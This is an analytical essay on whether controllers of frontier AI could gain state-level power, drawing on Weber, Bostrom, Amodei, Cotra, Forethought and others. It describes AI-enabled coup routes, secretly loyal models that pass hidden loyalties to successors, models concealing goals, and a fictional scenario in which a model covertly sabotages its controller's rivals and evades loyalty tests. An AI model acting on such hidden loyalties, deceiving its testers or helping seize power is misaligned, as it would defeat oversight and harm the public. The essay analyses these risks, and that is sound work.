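# State-level power from frontier AI, and what it could do to the aims of those who control it

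## What state-level power means and who would control frontier AI

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, most prominently OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States. Some researchers, and some of the people who run these companies, argue that whoever controls the most advanced systems could gain state-level power, meaning the ability to coerce, defend, gather intelligence, raise revenue or administer on a scale otherwise found only in states. If they are right, a few unelected people could make decisions that now belong to governments, and their aims would matter to everyone else. The argument is easy to overstate because "power" can mean anything from a large lobbying budget to an army.

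### Power, and the kinds of it that states have

Most later writers start from the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power. In *Economy and Society* (1922), Weber defines it as the probability that an actor in a social relationship can carry out "his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. Power in this sense is always power over somebody, so a company can be strong against its users and weak against a tax office. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt Weber for AI by defining power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. Their definition is broader because it doesn't require resistance, so a company whose chatbot quietly shifts what people believe has power even if nobody has ever pushed back. Weber's stricter definition works better for comparing companies with states,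 since states are the organisations that usually win when someone does push back.

Stead and Hobbs reserve the word "extreme" for a situation well beyond state-level power, in which a small group severely disempowers most people and entrenches itself so firmly that nobody can contest or reverse the result. Many ordinary states have armies and tax offices but fall far short of this.

Political scientists who measure the strength of states split it into parts. Hanson and Sigman, in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (2021), use three, which are extraction (raising revenue), coercion and administration. They expect the three to support one another. For example, taxes pay for police, and police help enforce tax collection. A list meant for AI should also include intelligence gathering separately, because AI systems already sort and interpret information, and it should include legitimacy. Weber described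 the state in 1919 as the body that claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force. Soldiers, clerks and taxpayers mostly comply without supervision, but a ruler without legitimacy has to buy or compel each act of compliance.

### What controlling an AI system consists of

A trained model is stored as a large file of numbers called parameters or weights. Anyone with a copy and enough suitable hardware can run the model, so of the things that give control over frontier AI, the file is the easiest to move and the most worth stealing.

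The hardware is harder to steal. Stead and Hobbs estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google own more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is one of those three, so a leading developer can own its model's parameters and still depend on another company for the machines. Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors.

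Control of a frontier system also includes control of its training instructions, meaning the data, reward signals and written rules that developers use to shape what a model will do and whom it will obey. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, as the technology advances, an insider could use this control to train in a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group against the system's apparent users. Finally, somebody decides who inside the company may use the system before release, without the limits that customers face, and how much hardware they may run it on. 80,000 Hours notes that companies already deploy some models without releasing them to the public. If the best systems stayed inside, only a few people could use the most capable AI, a situation called exclusive access.

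One person rarely controls all four of these things. Engineers handle the parameters and write the training code. Senior executives decide what to train, when to release it and how to divide the hardware, and a board can normally dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. Investors seldom work on a model directly, but they can elect directors if their shares carry votes. They can also refuse to put in more money, which gives them considerable influence over a company that runs at a loss, as OpenAI does. Some investors have further influence as large owners of hardware, including Microsoft, which has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google, which have invested in Anthropic.

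A government in a country like the United States ordinarily holds none of the four, but it has authority over everyone who does. It can restrict chip exports, regulate releases or, in the extreme case, take things by force. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries in *The Adolescence of Technology* that governments with large data centres on their soil could expropriate them and use the AI running there. He adds that hosting such a data centre does not confer the ability to push the frontier. A government that seized one would get the current model but would still lack the people who know how to build the next one.

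### From decisive strategic advantage to a "country of geniuses"

The idea that AI could make whoever controls it more powerful than any rival took its current form in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Bostrom wrote that it might give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, which *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes him as defining by a level of advantages "sufficient to enable complete world domination". In other words, the owner would have a large enough lead to secure its preferred outcomes against all rivals and to keep doing so.

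The lead would come from an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research and the better systems that result speed it up further. The blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965 and argues that the size of the lead depends on how fast the explosion happens. If one project goes from human level to far beyond it in hours or weeks, it may reach technologies that its rivals are decades from developing. If this takes months or years, which pimpale thinks is more likely with today's language models, several projects advance together and none gets far ahead.

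Bostrom distinguished having the advantage from being willing to use it. pimpale would merge the two, arguing that a weapon its owner would never fire hardly counts as decisive. Merging them is reasonable for a military planner, but Bostrom's distinction is better for studying how power might change its holder's aims, because the merged definition already assumes an answer about willingness.

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea into American policy debate with his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Writing mainly about states, he predicted that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't." *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) quotes this prediction and criticises the race he described. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) treats the belief in such an advantage as one of three competing doctrines, and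 nobody has settled which is right.

Amodei's essay, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covered on January 26, turned the abstraction into a picture. Suppose that around 2027 a country of 50 million people appears somewhere in the world, every one of them more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. They work so fast that they take ten cognitive actions for each one that anybody else takes. Amodei asks what a national security adviser ought to worry about, and gives five answers:

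- The country might have hostile intentions of its own.
- Terrorists might hire some of its people.
- A dictator or "rogue corporate actor" that built and controlled it might use it to dominate the world.
- It might wreck the economy merely by competing in it.
- The speed of change might destabilise everything else.

The "country" stands for what he calls powerful AI, a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can work for days or weeks at a time on anything a person can do through a computer, and runs as millions of copies on the hardware used to train it.

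The picture is of an enormous amount of skilled labour in one place. Large undertakings, public or private, have so far needed many human workers. By 80,000 Hours' count, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Whoever leads so many people has to convince them that the work is at least acceptable, while someone with an AI workforce might not have to convince anybody. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei raises the population to 100 million and assigns ten million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence and general science.

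The thought experiment is less convincing when it comes to making drones. Ten million brilliant minds can design a drone and plan the factory, but they still need the factory itself, metal and months to make the drones. Amodei's definition allows that the physical world may slow the system down, and he answers that AI could take over existing robots and speed up the building of new ones. That may be true, but it is a forecast about robotics that the thought experiment does not demonstrate. The country of geniuses also has no territory, taxpayers, courts or recognition from other countries, and its data centre depends on a real country's land and electricity.

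Amodei's analogy also leaves open who would direct the geniuses. He concedes that it is imperfect because their motivations could range from complete obedience to something quite alien. If they obey, "country" is slightly misleading, because they would be closer to an immense staff, and whatever power they produced would belong to the people directing them.

Amodei also has a commercial interest in how people see AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that David Sacks, Donald Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of fearmongering to influence regulators, and that the company has a defence contract worth up to $200 million. The accusation deserves consideration, but it fits poorly with Amodei's ranking of the actors most likely to misuse AI to seize power, which includes AI companies, presumably his own among them.

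### AI companies beside states

Money is the easiest thing to compare. *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (The Energy Mag, 2026) cites audited figures that the *Financial Times* obtained. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the American totals, and Chatham House gives the European one.

| Spending | Amount | Source |
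|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, all spending, 2025 | about $34 billion | The Energy Mag |
| OpenAI, research and development, 2025 | about $19 billion | The Energy Mag |
| US private investment in AI, 2024 | over $109 billion | Segal |
| US government, nondefence AI research and development, fiscal 2025 | about $3.3 billion | Segal |
| European Union, defence, 2025 | about €381 billion | Chatham House |

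OpenAI alone spent nearly six times as much on research and development as the US government spent on nondefence AI research. But its total spending was less than a tenth of the EU's defence spending. According to 80,000 Hours, no company earns as much as 1% of world output. A state can also tax people whether or not they like what it does, while OpenAI needed others to choose to cover its net loss, which widened sharply in 2025.

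Companies have more computing power than governments. If three companies control over two-thirds of AI computing capacity, all governments and other firms share less than a third. Segal's figures place about 75% of the performance of the world's large AI chip clusters in the United States and 15% in China as of May 2025, regardless of who owns the clusters. Location also matters because it determines which country's police can enter the facilities.

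Some AI companies partly resemble states in their capacity for intelligence gathering. They have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users, and they know things about their own models that governments do not. Segal warns that a sudden jump in capability could catch governments unprepared. But the companies lack an intelligence service's legal power to intercept, compel and keep secrets. In administration, they resemble states only online, since they do not register births, run courts or collect rubbish. Segal cites the political analyst Ian Bremmer's view that technology companies exercise "a form of sovereignty" over digital space, and adds that they could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute.

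AI companies are not comparable to states in armed force or legitimacy. No AI company has an army, and one that wanted a force to rival the state's would have to build it in secret. As pimpale observes, states can usually display a weapon and benefit from the threat, whereas an AI company's secret drone swarm is useful only until the state finds out. Amodei himself says that AI companies mainly lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state", so much of what an AI-run autocracy would require is illegal for them to build, or at least exceedingly suspicious.

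### Three claims that need different evidence

People who say that AI companies rival states may mean that the companies have great influence now. This is clear from their money, computing power and number of users, and accepting it doesn't require a theory of superintelligence.

They may mean instead that a company has state-level capability in one particular field. The evidence on this is recent, and developers disagree about it. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) estimated in February that the United States had more than five million AI chips, which could produce in a day several times as much text as all the books ever written. But they judged that nobody could yet use that much output to change the foundations of a nation's power. A few months later, Amodei took the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model,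 as proof that AI models had become tools of national strategic consequence. Both views can be true, because a tool can matter a great deal to national strategy even if the company that made it has neither the legal cover nor the organisation to use it as a state would. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, made the related point that AI's effect on armies depends mostly on how well they absorb it.

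The boldest claim, that a company could one day overpower a state, is conjecture and needs much more to go right for the company than the weaker claims do. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that superintelligence would be militarily decisive against a nuclear-armed state only if it undermined that state's ability to threaten retaliation. Amodei doubts that nuclear deterrence would hold against a "country of geniuses", but he says he is not sure.

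Whether an AI project could gain state-level power also depends on its size. In KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter, participants worked from an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold rise in productivity, equivalent to $10 trillion, to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano noted that a 1,000-fold rise would still leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Budgets have since grown, and starting from OpenAI's $34 billion, reaching $10 trillion would take a rise of about 300-fold. That is still enormous, but no longer absurd to people who expect an intelligence explosion. Another participant in the 2014 discussion objected that a project need not outproduce the whole world if it can beat the part that matters, such as the armies.

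Christiano's main reason for doubt was that a firm becoming economically dominant would be far more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start taking other people's without serious repercussions. He made an exception for a sudden change in the value of resources. If AI research quickly went from a tiny share of the economy to most of its value, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could hold 90% before anyone thought to confiscate them.

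## How control of AI could turn into power over a state

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes how AI research could cause a change as sudden as the one Christiano had in mind. Her June 5 essay follows a company from a lead of a few months to the point where the police and the army cannot do their work without it.

### From a small lead to dependence on one supplier

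Cotra first argues that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. This is already true in software, where AI systems find so many vulnerabilities that developers rely on AI to patch them in time. Cotra thinks auditors may come to need AI against automated fraud, readers against propaganda, and police against drones that can hunt a person down anywhere. In this forecast, every army would eventually depend on AI for protection against other countries' AI.

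So much dependence would be dangerous if the systems were misaligned, meaning that they pursued goals their developers never intended. Cotra considers a case in which the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries cooperate to disempower both governments. But she thinks the situation would be precarious even without misalignment, because one developer might have the only system worth relying on.

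No developer has that position today. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, and Cotra calls ChatGPT and Claude fairly interchangeable, so a government that distrusts one supplier can switch to another. An intelligence explosion would change this. Companies would make much more progress each month, so a lead of a few months would mean a larger gap in capability. Cotra sees a good chance that a company with such a lead around the time AI matches human researchers would soon have a system vastly more powerful than any competitor's. In that case, Cotra says, other companies' AI would be inadequate for defending against that system, and people might have to rely entirely on the system itself for protection.

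If the company sells the system, law enforcement and the military come to rely on it completely. If the company has trained it to obey the chief executive rather than the ordinary chain of command, the US government would in effect be in the hands of foreign double agents, as Cotra puts it. If the company instead keeps the system to itself, it alone has a vast superintelligent workforce, which might rapidly develop weapons that threaten the US military. Cotra proposes safeguards against both outcomes, all of which need an outside party to check that companies comply.

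A company that sells AI to an army would gain power over it only if the AI replaced personnel such as pilots and the company had settled in advance whom the AI obeys. Armies already depend on private companies for aircraft and ammunition, and a manufacturer can cause serious trouble by withholding spare parts, but it cannot order the aircraft to take off because the pilots answer to the air force. A company that keeps its AI private would instead need factories, materials and enough time before the government notices.

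### What a three-month lead could be worth

Cotra gives no figures for how much a lead would grow, but data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, allow a rough calculation. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests of AI models into a single score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score has recently risen by about 15 points a year. At that rate, a three-month lead is 15 × 3/12, or a little under 4 points.

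If research ran ten times faster and the index kept pace, the best score would rise by 150 points a year, and the same three-month lead would amount to about 37 points. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a score of 167 for that OpenAI model in September 2026. The lead would be nearly as large as the 41 points the best models gained in those three and a half years.

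The calculation assumes both the factor of ten and that the index would rise in proportion to the speed of research, which also needs chips and experiments. But the result depends most on how fast the second-placed company works. The calculation has it working at the ordinary pace for those three months while the leader works ten times as fast. This is plausible if the speed-up comes from a model that the leader keeps to itself, because a company three months behind needs three months to build one as good. It is much less plausible if both companies can use the same research tools.

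The table starts from a lead of 3.75 points and has the leader working at ten times the ordinary pace throughout.

| What the follower does | Gap after three months | Gap after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Never speeds up | 37.5 points | about 71 points |
| Speeds up tenfold, three months after the leader | 37.5 points | 37.5 points |
| Speeds up fivefold, at the same time as the leader | 22.5 points | about 41 points |
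| Speeds up tenfold, at the same time as the leader | 3.75 points | 3.75 points |

Cotra's argument therefore still holds if the follower eventually speeds up as much as the leader, as long as it does so three months later. It fails if the two speed up at the same time, in which case the lead in points stays the same and the lead in time shrinks from three months to about nine days.

A lead can also grow without end when both sides follow exactly the same path. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) contains a toy example in which an economy's growth keeps accelerating, so that its size at time t is e^(t²). An economy with a head start of one unit of time has size e^((t+1)²). The ratio between the two is e^(2t+1), which is about 20 at t = 1 and about 150 at t = 2. Under ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would stay constant. So if growth accelerates in this way, a company with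 a head start could outgrow everyone else even if its rivals do all the same things a little later.

Index points measure how well models do on tests, not how much power they give a company, and nobody knows how many points a company would need to defeat an army. The best score rose by 41 points between 2023 and 2026, but no AI company acquired an army, partly because rivals and customers got better models at nearly the same time. Still, the comparison suggests that a government whose engineers had only GPT-4 would probably lose control of much of its software to an attacker with GPT-6 Astra. What else it lost would depend on how much of the state ran on that software and on what its soldiers and officials did.

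### Why rulers have needed other people

Companies with superior weapons have existed for a long time, but in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought says he knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own products to stage a coup. He offers two explanations. Weapons need soldiers to operate them, and the military trains those soldiers, who are strongly committed to the law. A country also buys from several manufacturers, which would all have to conspire. Companies have occasionally arranged coups abroad, as in the "banana republics", but those were typically rich American firms operating in very poor countries.

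Dean Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, extends the point about soldiers to everyone a government relies on. He published the essay on August 20 on a new OpenAI blog, as a member of the company's Strategic Futures team, but says the views are his own. Ball argues that political power has always rested on labour. Rulers needed soldiers and police willing to use force, officials to run the bureaucracy, and working people willing to pay the taxes that funded it all. They therefore had to bargain with these people, and the modern state grew out of that long and uneven bargaining.

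Ball cites the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who argued that rulers have only opinion to support them, because the governed always have force on their side. Hume allowed that a Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but held that he still had to lead his guards like men, by their opinion. A ruler can therefore need the cooperation of only a small number of people, but every ruler so far has needed some.

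Modern cases fit this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that even dictators rely on a coalition of supporters, who can abandon or overthrow them. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana. Its soldiers had the guns, but the country could not function well without everyone else, and the government eventually handed power back to a more democratic one after discontent had spread through many parts of society.

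Automation could remove this need. Ball thinks states may soon be able to use force at home and abroad without cooperative soldiers or police, raise revenue from the output of data centres instead of people's work, and automate much of the bureaucracy. The public could keep voting but have very little bargaining power.

Countries rich in oil or minerals offer a partial historical parallel for a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes. They often suffer from a "resource curse", in which a government that lives on resource revenue becomes less accountable to its citizens. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, suggests that revenue from taxing AI companies could have the same effect. But an oil-rich government still needs soldiers to guard the wells and officials to spend the money, and it has to keep those people reasonably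 content. No ruler has yet been able to do without soldiers, officials and taxpayers at once, so what such a ruler would do is conjecture.

Ball writes mainly about what governments could do to their own people. The same reasoning applies to companies because somebody has to decide whom the automated soldiers and officials obey, and the developer controls their training.

### Whom an AI workforce would obey

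The Forethought report is the most detailed treatment of this question. It considers AI systems far more capable than today's, which could surpass top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and control robots that replace soldiers. The report estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably run millions or billions of copies of such a system, if each copy used no more computation than a human brain. It identifies three ways a few people could use these systems against a state.

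In the simplest case, the AI systems in an institution are openly loyal to its leader. Human soldiers sometimes refuse illegal orders, and the expectation of refusal helps deter leaders from giving them. AI systems could obey such orders even if nobody were planning a coup. In one of Forethought's illustrations, a military facing a dangerous rival buys robots in a hurry. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first, so the robots obey some illegal orders.

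Better instructions for an AI system would be hard to write, because authorities in a constitutional crisis disagree about what the law is, and the system would have to side with one of them. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says the US Constitution is clearly meant to limit a president's control of the military, but he cannot be confident that its text would forbid a robot army that just obeys the commander-in-chief. Loyalty to one person could therefore result from automating an existing chain of command without enough thought.

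The head of a company has no such public claim on an army's obedience and would have to rely on AI systems that were secretly loyal. Forethought is particularly concerned that such a loyalty could spread. AI systems would increasingly build their own successors, so a system with a secret loyalty could pass it on, and that loyalty might reach the military years after anyone could have noticed its origin.

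Researchers have trained AI models that conceal their goals until they can act on them, so the idea of secret loyalties has some experimental support. But Forethought judged that the deception developers could train into models in 2025 was basic and easy to discover, and that putting a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing would be very difficult. It expects this to become easier as AI research is automated, because fewer people would be watching. Detection would improve too, and nobody can say yet whether it will improve faster than concealment.

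Exclusive access to AI could turn into power over a state even if the government itself uses no AI. Forethought expects access to narrow in two ways. First, the number of leading developers may fall as costs rise, as an intelligence explosion puts one company well ahead of the rest, or as a government merges several projects into one. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Second, access may narrow inside each company. Many employees can now use the best models because the company needs them to do its research. If AI took over that research, only senior executives might still have access, and they could ask for it without the usual restrictions, arguing that this made them more productive.

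These dangers make one another worse. If the AI systems that do a company's research obey only its chief executive, he no longer has to persuade human engineers to build a secret loyalty into the next model. A model with a secret loyalty can give the person it serves exclusive access to its full capabilities by performing less well for everyone else. A head of state with exclusive access could get better advice than any opponent on how to get loyal systems adopted.

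### Three routes to taking over a state

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson distinguishes three routes to power over a state. The first is a military coup, in which somebody illegitimately seizes control of the existing armed forces. The second is a private army, which he calls "self-built hard power". In the third, elected leaders use AI to dismantle the checks on their own power. Wiblin (2025) calls this autocratisation in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*.

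Forethought counts over 200 successful military coups between 1950 and 2010, but they are very rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers facing a coup mostly want to avoid killing one another, so they side with whoever they expect to win. A small part of an army can therefore succeed if the rest believes it is certain to win.

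Davidson infers that an army could be at risk before it is fully automated. If a tenth of its AI systems obeyed the plotters and the rest did nothing in a crisis, that tenth might be enough. The plotters might control those systems through the official chain of command, a secret loyalty or hacking. All of this depends on the military having already deployed highly autonomous weapons.

Building a private army has always been slow and hard to hide, because it takes many people a long time and some of them reveal it. Forethought argues that AI could design and manufacture weapons much faster and without any human workers. Cheap robots would matter a great deal, and the report cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot now costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 with mass production. In the report's hypothetical example, a company automates its own research, raises trillions of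 dollars and builds a huge number of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive switches the factories to making weapons.

In the illustration, the company can defend itself by the time anybody comes to confiscate its assets, which answers Christiano's point about confiscation. But most of the preparation would be visible, so a government that watched a company build factories on that scale would have plenty of warning, even if the last step was secret. This route also relies more than the other two on technology that doesn't exist.

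The erosion of democracy by leaders already in office has the best support in recent history. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but was widely considered authoritarian by 2020. AI could help a leader repeat this. Governments often have legal powers that they don't fully use because they lack the staff, and cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce the law selectively against opponents or watch many more people. A leader could also use AI to replace officials who might refuse an order or report it. A leader with sole access to the best AI would also have better political advice than the opposition.

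The evidence on that last advantage is mixed. From memory, Davidson cites two studies that found AI close to the most persuasive people, which surprised him. He expects skill at long-range political strategy to come later than skill at coding or mathematics, because there is no quick, clear signal of whether a political plan worked.

An AI company has exclusive access to its models by default, because it builds them and uses them first. A head of state would have to intervene heavily in development to get the same access, but can demand loyal systems in public and claim a legitimate reason. The company would have to keep its systems' loyalty secret for years, and a test invented later could expose it. It would also have to pass that loyalty on to the many specialised systems that would control weapons. On this comparison, the route with the most historical support is one in which a politician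 is in charge and the AI company is his supplier.

Davidson expects that even a president with a robot army would use no more force than necessary, because governing is easier when people regard the government as legitimate.

### A company head who rules without a coup

Alex Kastner (2025), in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, tells a story in which the company wins anyway. He wrote it with the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about superintelligence, and drew heavily on the Forethought report. The story makes four assumptions:

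- Developers learn in time how to give AI systems the goals they intend.
- Checking what goals a system actually has remains harder, so nobody catches a plot in progress.
- One company and one country have a commanding lead.
- The head of that company wants power and takes it when he gets the chance.

The AI Futures Project admits that the first two are in tension, because it is hard to be sure of giving a system the right goals if nobody can tell what goals it has.

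By July 2027 the fictional company OpenBrain has hundreds of thousands of AI programmers that are better than any human. Its chief executive founded it hoping to cure cancer and fix the climate, but he also likes being in control. He believes that the government will soon realise what he has built, and may then nationalise the company, regulate it out of existence or misuse the technology. AI systems already do most of the company's research, with few people watching, and in August he uses them to make the next model secretly loyal to him. He puts off deciding whether and how to use that loyalty.

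A few months later, the president sets up an oversight committee of officials and company representatives, and the chief executive loses his special access. But the model is already loyal to him, and it makes its successor loyal to him too. In early 2028 the government, partly under the model's influence, merges the rival American projects into OpenBrain's. The heads of the rival companies are suspicious and get permission to test the model for hidden loyalties. By now it is too capable for their tests, and with China close behind, nobody in government is willing to stop using it.

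During 2028 the model spreads through the economy, the government and the armed forces. It advises nearly everyone, but gives the chief executive better advice and occasionally sabotages his rivals. A politician close to him wins the presidential election and makes him a special adviser. He could probably stage a coup at this point but sees no need to. He becomes a kind of shogun, like the military rulers who governed Japan in the emperor's name, while the president and Congress keep their formal authority. He also becomes more megalomaniacal.

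Amodei observes that AI companies lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. Kastner's story describes one way around this. The chief executive gains control of the people and systems that run the existing army, tax office and courts instead of building his own, and voters continue to provide the legitimacy. Ball also worries about this outcome, in which elections continue but decide very little.

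For the CEO to succeed in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, he has to act just before oversight begins, every later check has to fail, and the president, the military and his competitors all have to end up depending on the same model. Kastner presents this as one of a few plausible stories that seem to him about equally likely. Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance of a company head becoming dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming that AI itself doesn't take over. They also believe that a sufficiently concerned government could prevent such a dictatorship, and more easily than it could prevent misalignment.

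The chief executive also takes a large risk, because he cannot tell an AI that serves him faithfully from one that is using him and will turn on him later. He cannot inspect its goals any better than his rivals can. To go ahead, he has to be unreasonably confident that he is in control.

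## What could stop an AI company from reaching that power

In Kastner's story, the chief executive wins because his rivals, the government and the people testing his model all fail to stop him. Sceptics expect at least one of them to succeed. They also point out that weapons take time to build and that other countries have nuclear weapons. All of these objections have replies, though some replies are much better than others.

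### Rivals that stay close

For now, the leading AI companies have only small leads over their rivals, and the lead changes hands. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many tests of AI models into one score, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 53 each in *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (September 2026). By the end of that month, it had given Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, score lower. *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (SiliconANGLE, September 2026) describes the best of them, for which the Chinese company Xiaomi claims a score of 46.3. A country that lost access to every American model and switched to this one would drop about 7 to 12 points on the index, which is a real loss but would not leave it defenceless.

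*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a pitch deck in which Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles." The scores of September 2026 don't seem to show such a lead yet.

AI companies that are close in capability today might not stay close during an intelligence explosion, so it matters a lot whether AI has begun to speed up AI research. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used its own models as raters and estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original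 authors rejected both results.

If automation had already made research much faster, the best models should be improving faster too. Epoch AI's index showed no sign of this by September 2026. The top score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra that September, or about 16 points a year, close to the earlier rate.

News since then points towards acceleration. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) discusses a claim that AI progress has doubled, and why revenue growth is slowing anyway. The claim comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI starts to automate AI research.

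Doubling the leader's speed would widen a small lead much less than a tenfold speed-up would. If a leader worked twice as fast as its nearest rival for three months, a lead of 3.75 points on Epoch AI's index would grow to 7.5 points, compared with 37.5 if it worked ten times as fast.

The leader's advantage may be larger than it appears from released models, though. In an essay for Forethought (2026), James Tillman describes models that keep improving when a company gives them far more computing power for a task than they used on any task in training. An earlier reasoning model trained to reason for up to 100,000 tokens (word fragments) did no better when allowed a million. A company that wanted to use 10²⁴ calculations on one very important problem, such as finding a more efficient way to train AI, would first have had to use that many on each of many training problems. With the newer kind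 of model, it can use much less computing power in training and then devote a large amount to the one problem it cares about.

Tillman thinks that AI companies began to master this only in the last twelve months, perhaps only in some fields, and that outsiders mostly can't see it. If so, two companies with equally good public models could be getting very different results in private, and the one with more hardware would be ahead.

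A company could lose a year's lead in an afternoon if its model were stolen. Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel that security at leading AI companies is not strong enough, and that if one of them built a very powerful system and held it back for safety reasons, there is a good chance that the system or the techniques behind it would leak. The thief would still need hardware to run the stolen model, and China has much less of it than the United States.

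Governments could also try to keep the companies level. Cotra is wary of this because it would be hard to do precisely and a tighter race leaves developers less room to make their systems safe. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally. The leader would still be ahead, but its competitors could do their research with the same tools.

### Factories and field tests

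A company could have far more intelligent AI than anyone else and still lack the weapons to use that lead in a conflict. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that an invention changes the world only as fast as people and organisations can adopt it, which usually takes decades. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* classes such views as the "replacement doctrine", which holds that AI will take over much human work without giving anyone a weapon that can defeat everyone else.

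Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* similarly criticizes forecasts that come from the "frictionless environments of spreadsheets". Its two authors say they have no special knowledge of AI, but they have spent much of their careers on how technologies develop and spread.

The time needed for physical work could limit how much AI speeds up weapons development. Suppose a new weapon takes five years, two for research and design and three for building factories, making parts and testing prototypes. An AI that did all the research and design instantly would cut the total to three years. To cut it to six months, the company would also have to do the physical work six times as fast, including missile tests that reasoning alone can't replace.

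Narayanan and Kapoor's point about slow adoption applies less to a company that uses its model for its own purposes. Hospitals and banks may take twenty years to reorganise around AI, but a chief executive planning to seize power needs only his own company to adopt it. He might not need new weapons either. Forethought suggests that AI systems with strong hacking abilities could take control of autonomous weapons and robots that the military has already deployed. As in an ordinary coup, controlling a small part of the armed forces might be enough.

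This reply holds only to the extent that armies have automated, because nobody can hack a rifle. Where soldiers still carry and aim most of the weapons, even a company with a very capable model has a serious shortage of force. A government can prolong that shortage by being slow to hand weapons over to software.

### The government at home

Data centres and factories are also physical sites, usually within reach of the police. *AI Researchers Don’t Understand the State* complains that people who work on AI imagine a game between companies "on a board where governments are part of the scenery". Many researchers join whichever company they consider the good one, to help it win. But the author argues that winning would require a "pivotal act", which means preventing everyone else on Earth from building AI irresponsibly, because otherwise a competitor could release a dangerous system a month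 later. No company could stop everyone else without gaining control of every government, and the author asks why governments would let it.

A government can arrest an AI company's executives, cut off its electricity, seize its hardware or nationalise it, all without having a better AI model. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) argues that the head of an AI company would probably fail if he acted alone, mainly because the company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The post appeared under the username nonplus and links to Forethought's newsletter.

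Government intervention works only if officials notice the danger in time. They would notice a drone factory, but a company's AI could make its own successor much more capable without any visible change to the building. Officials also need police and soldiers who can act without the company's systems, and they would lose that ability if the government came to depend on those systems in the way Cotra describes. Finally, officials have to want to act, and a president who believes that China is close behind may leave a dangerous company alone rather than cripple it.

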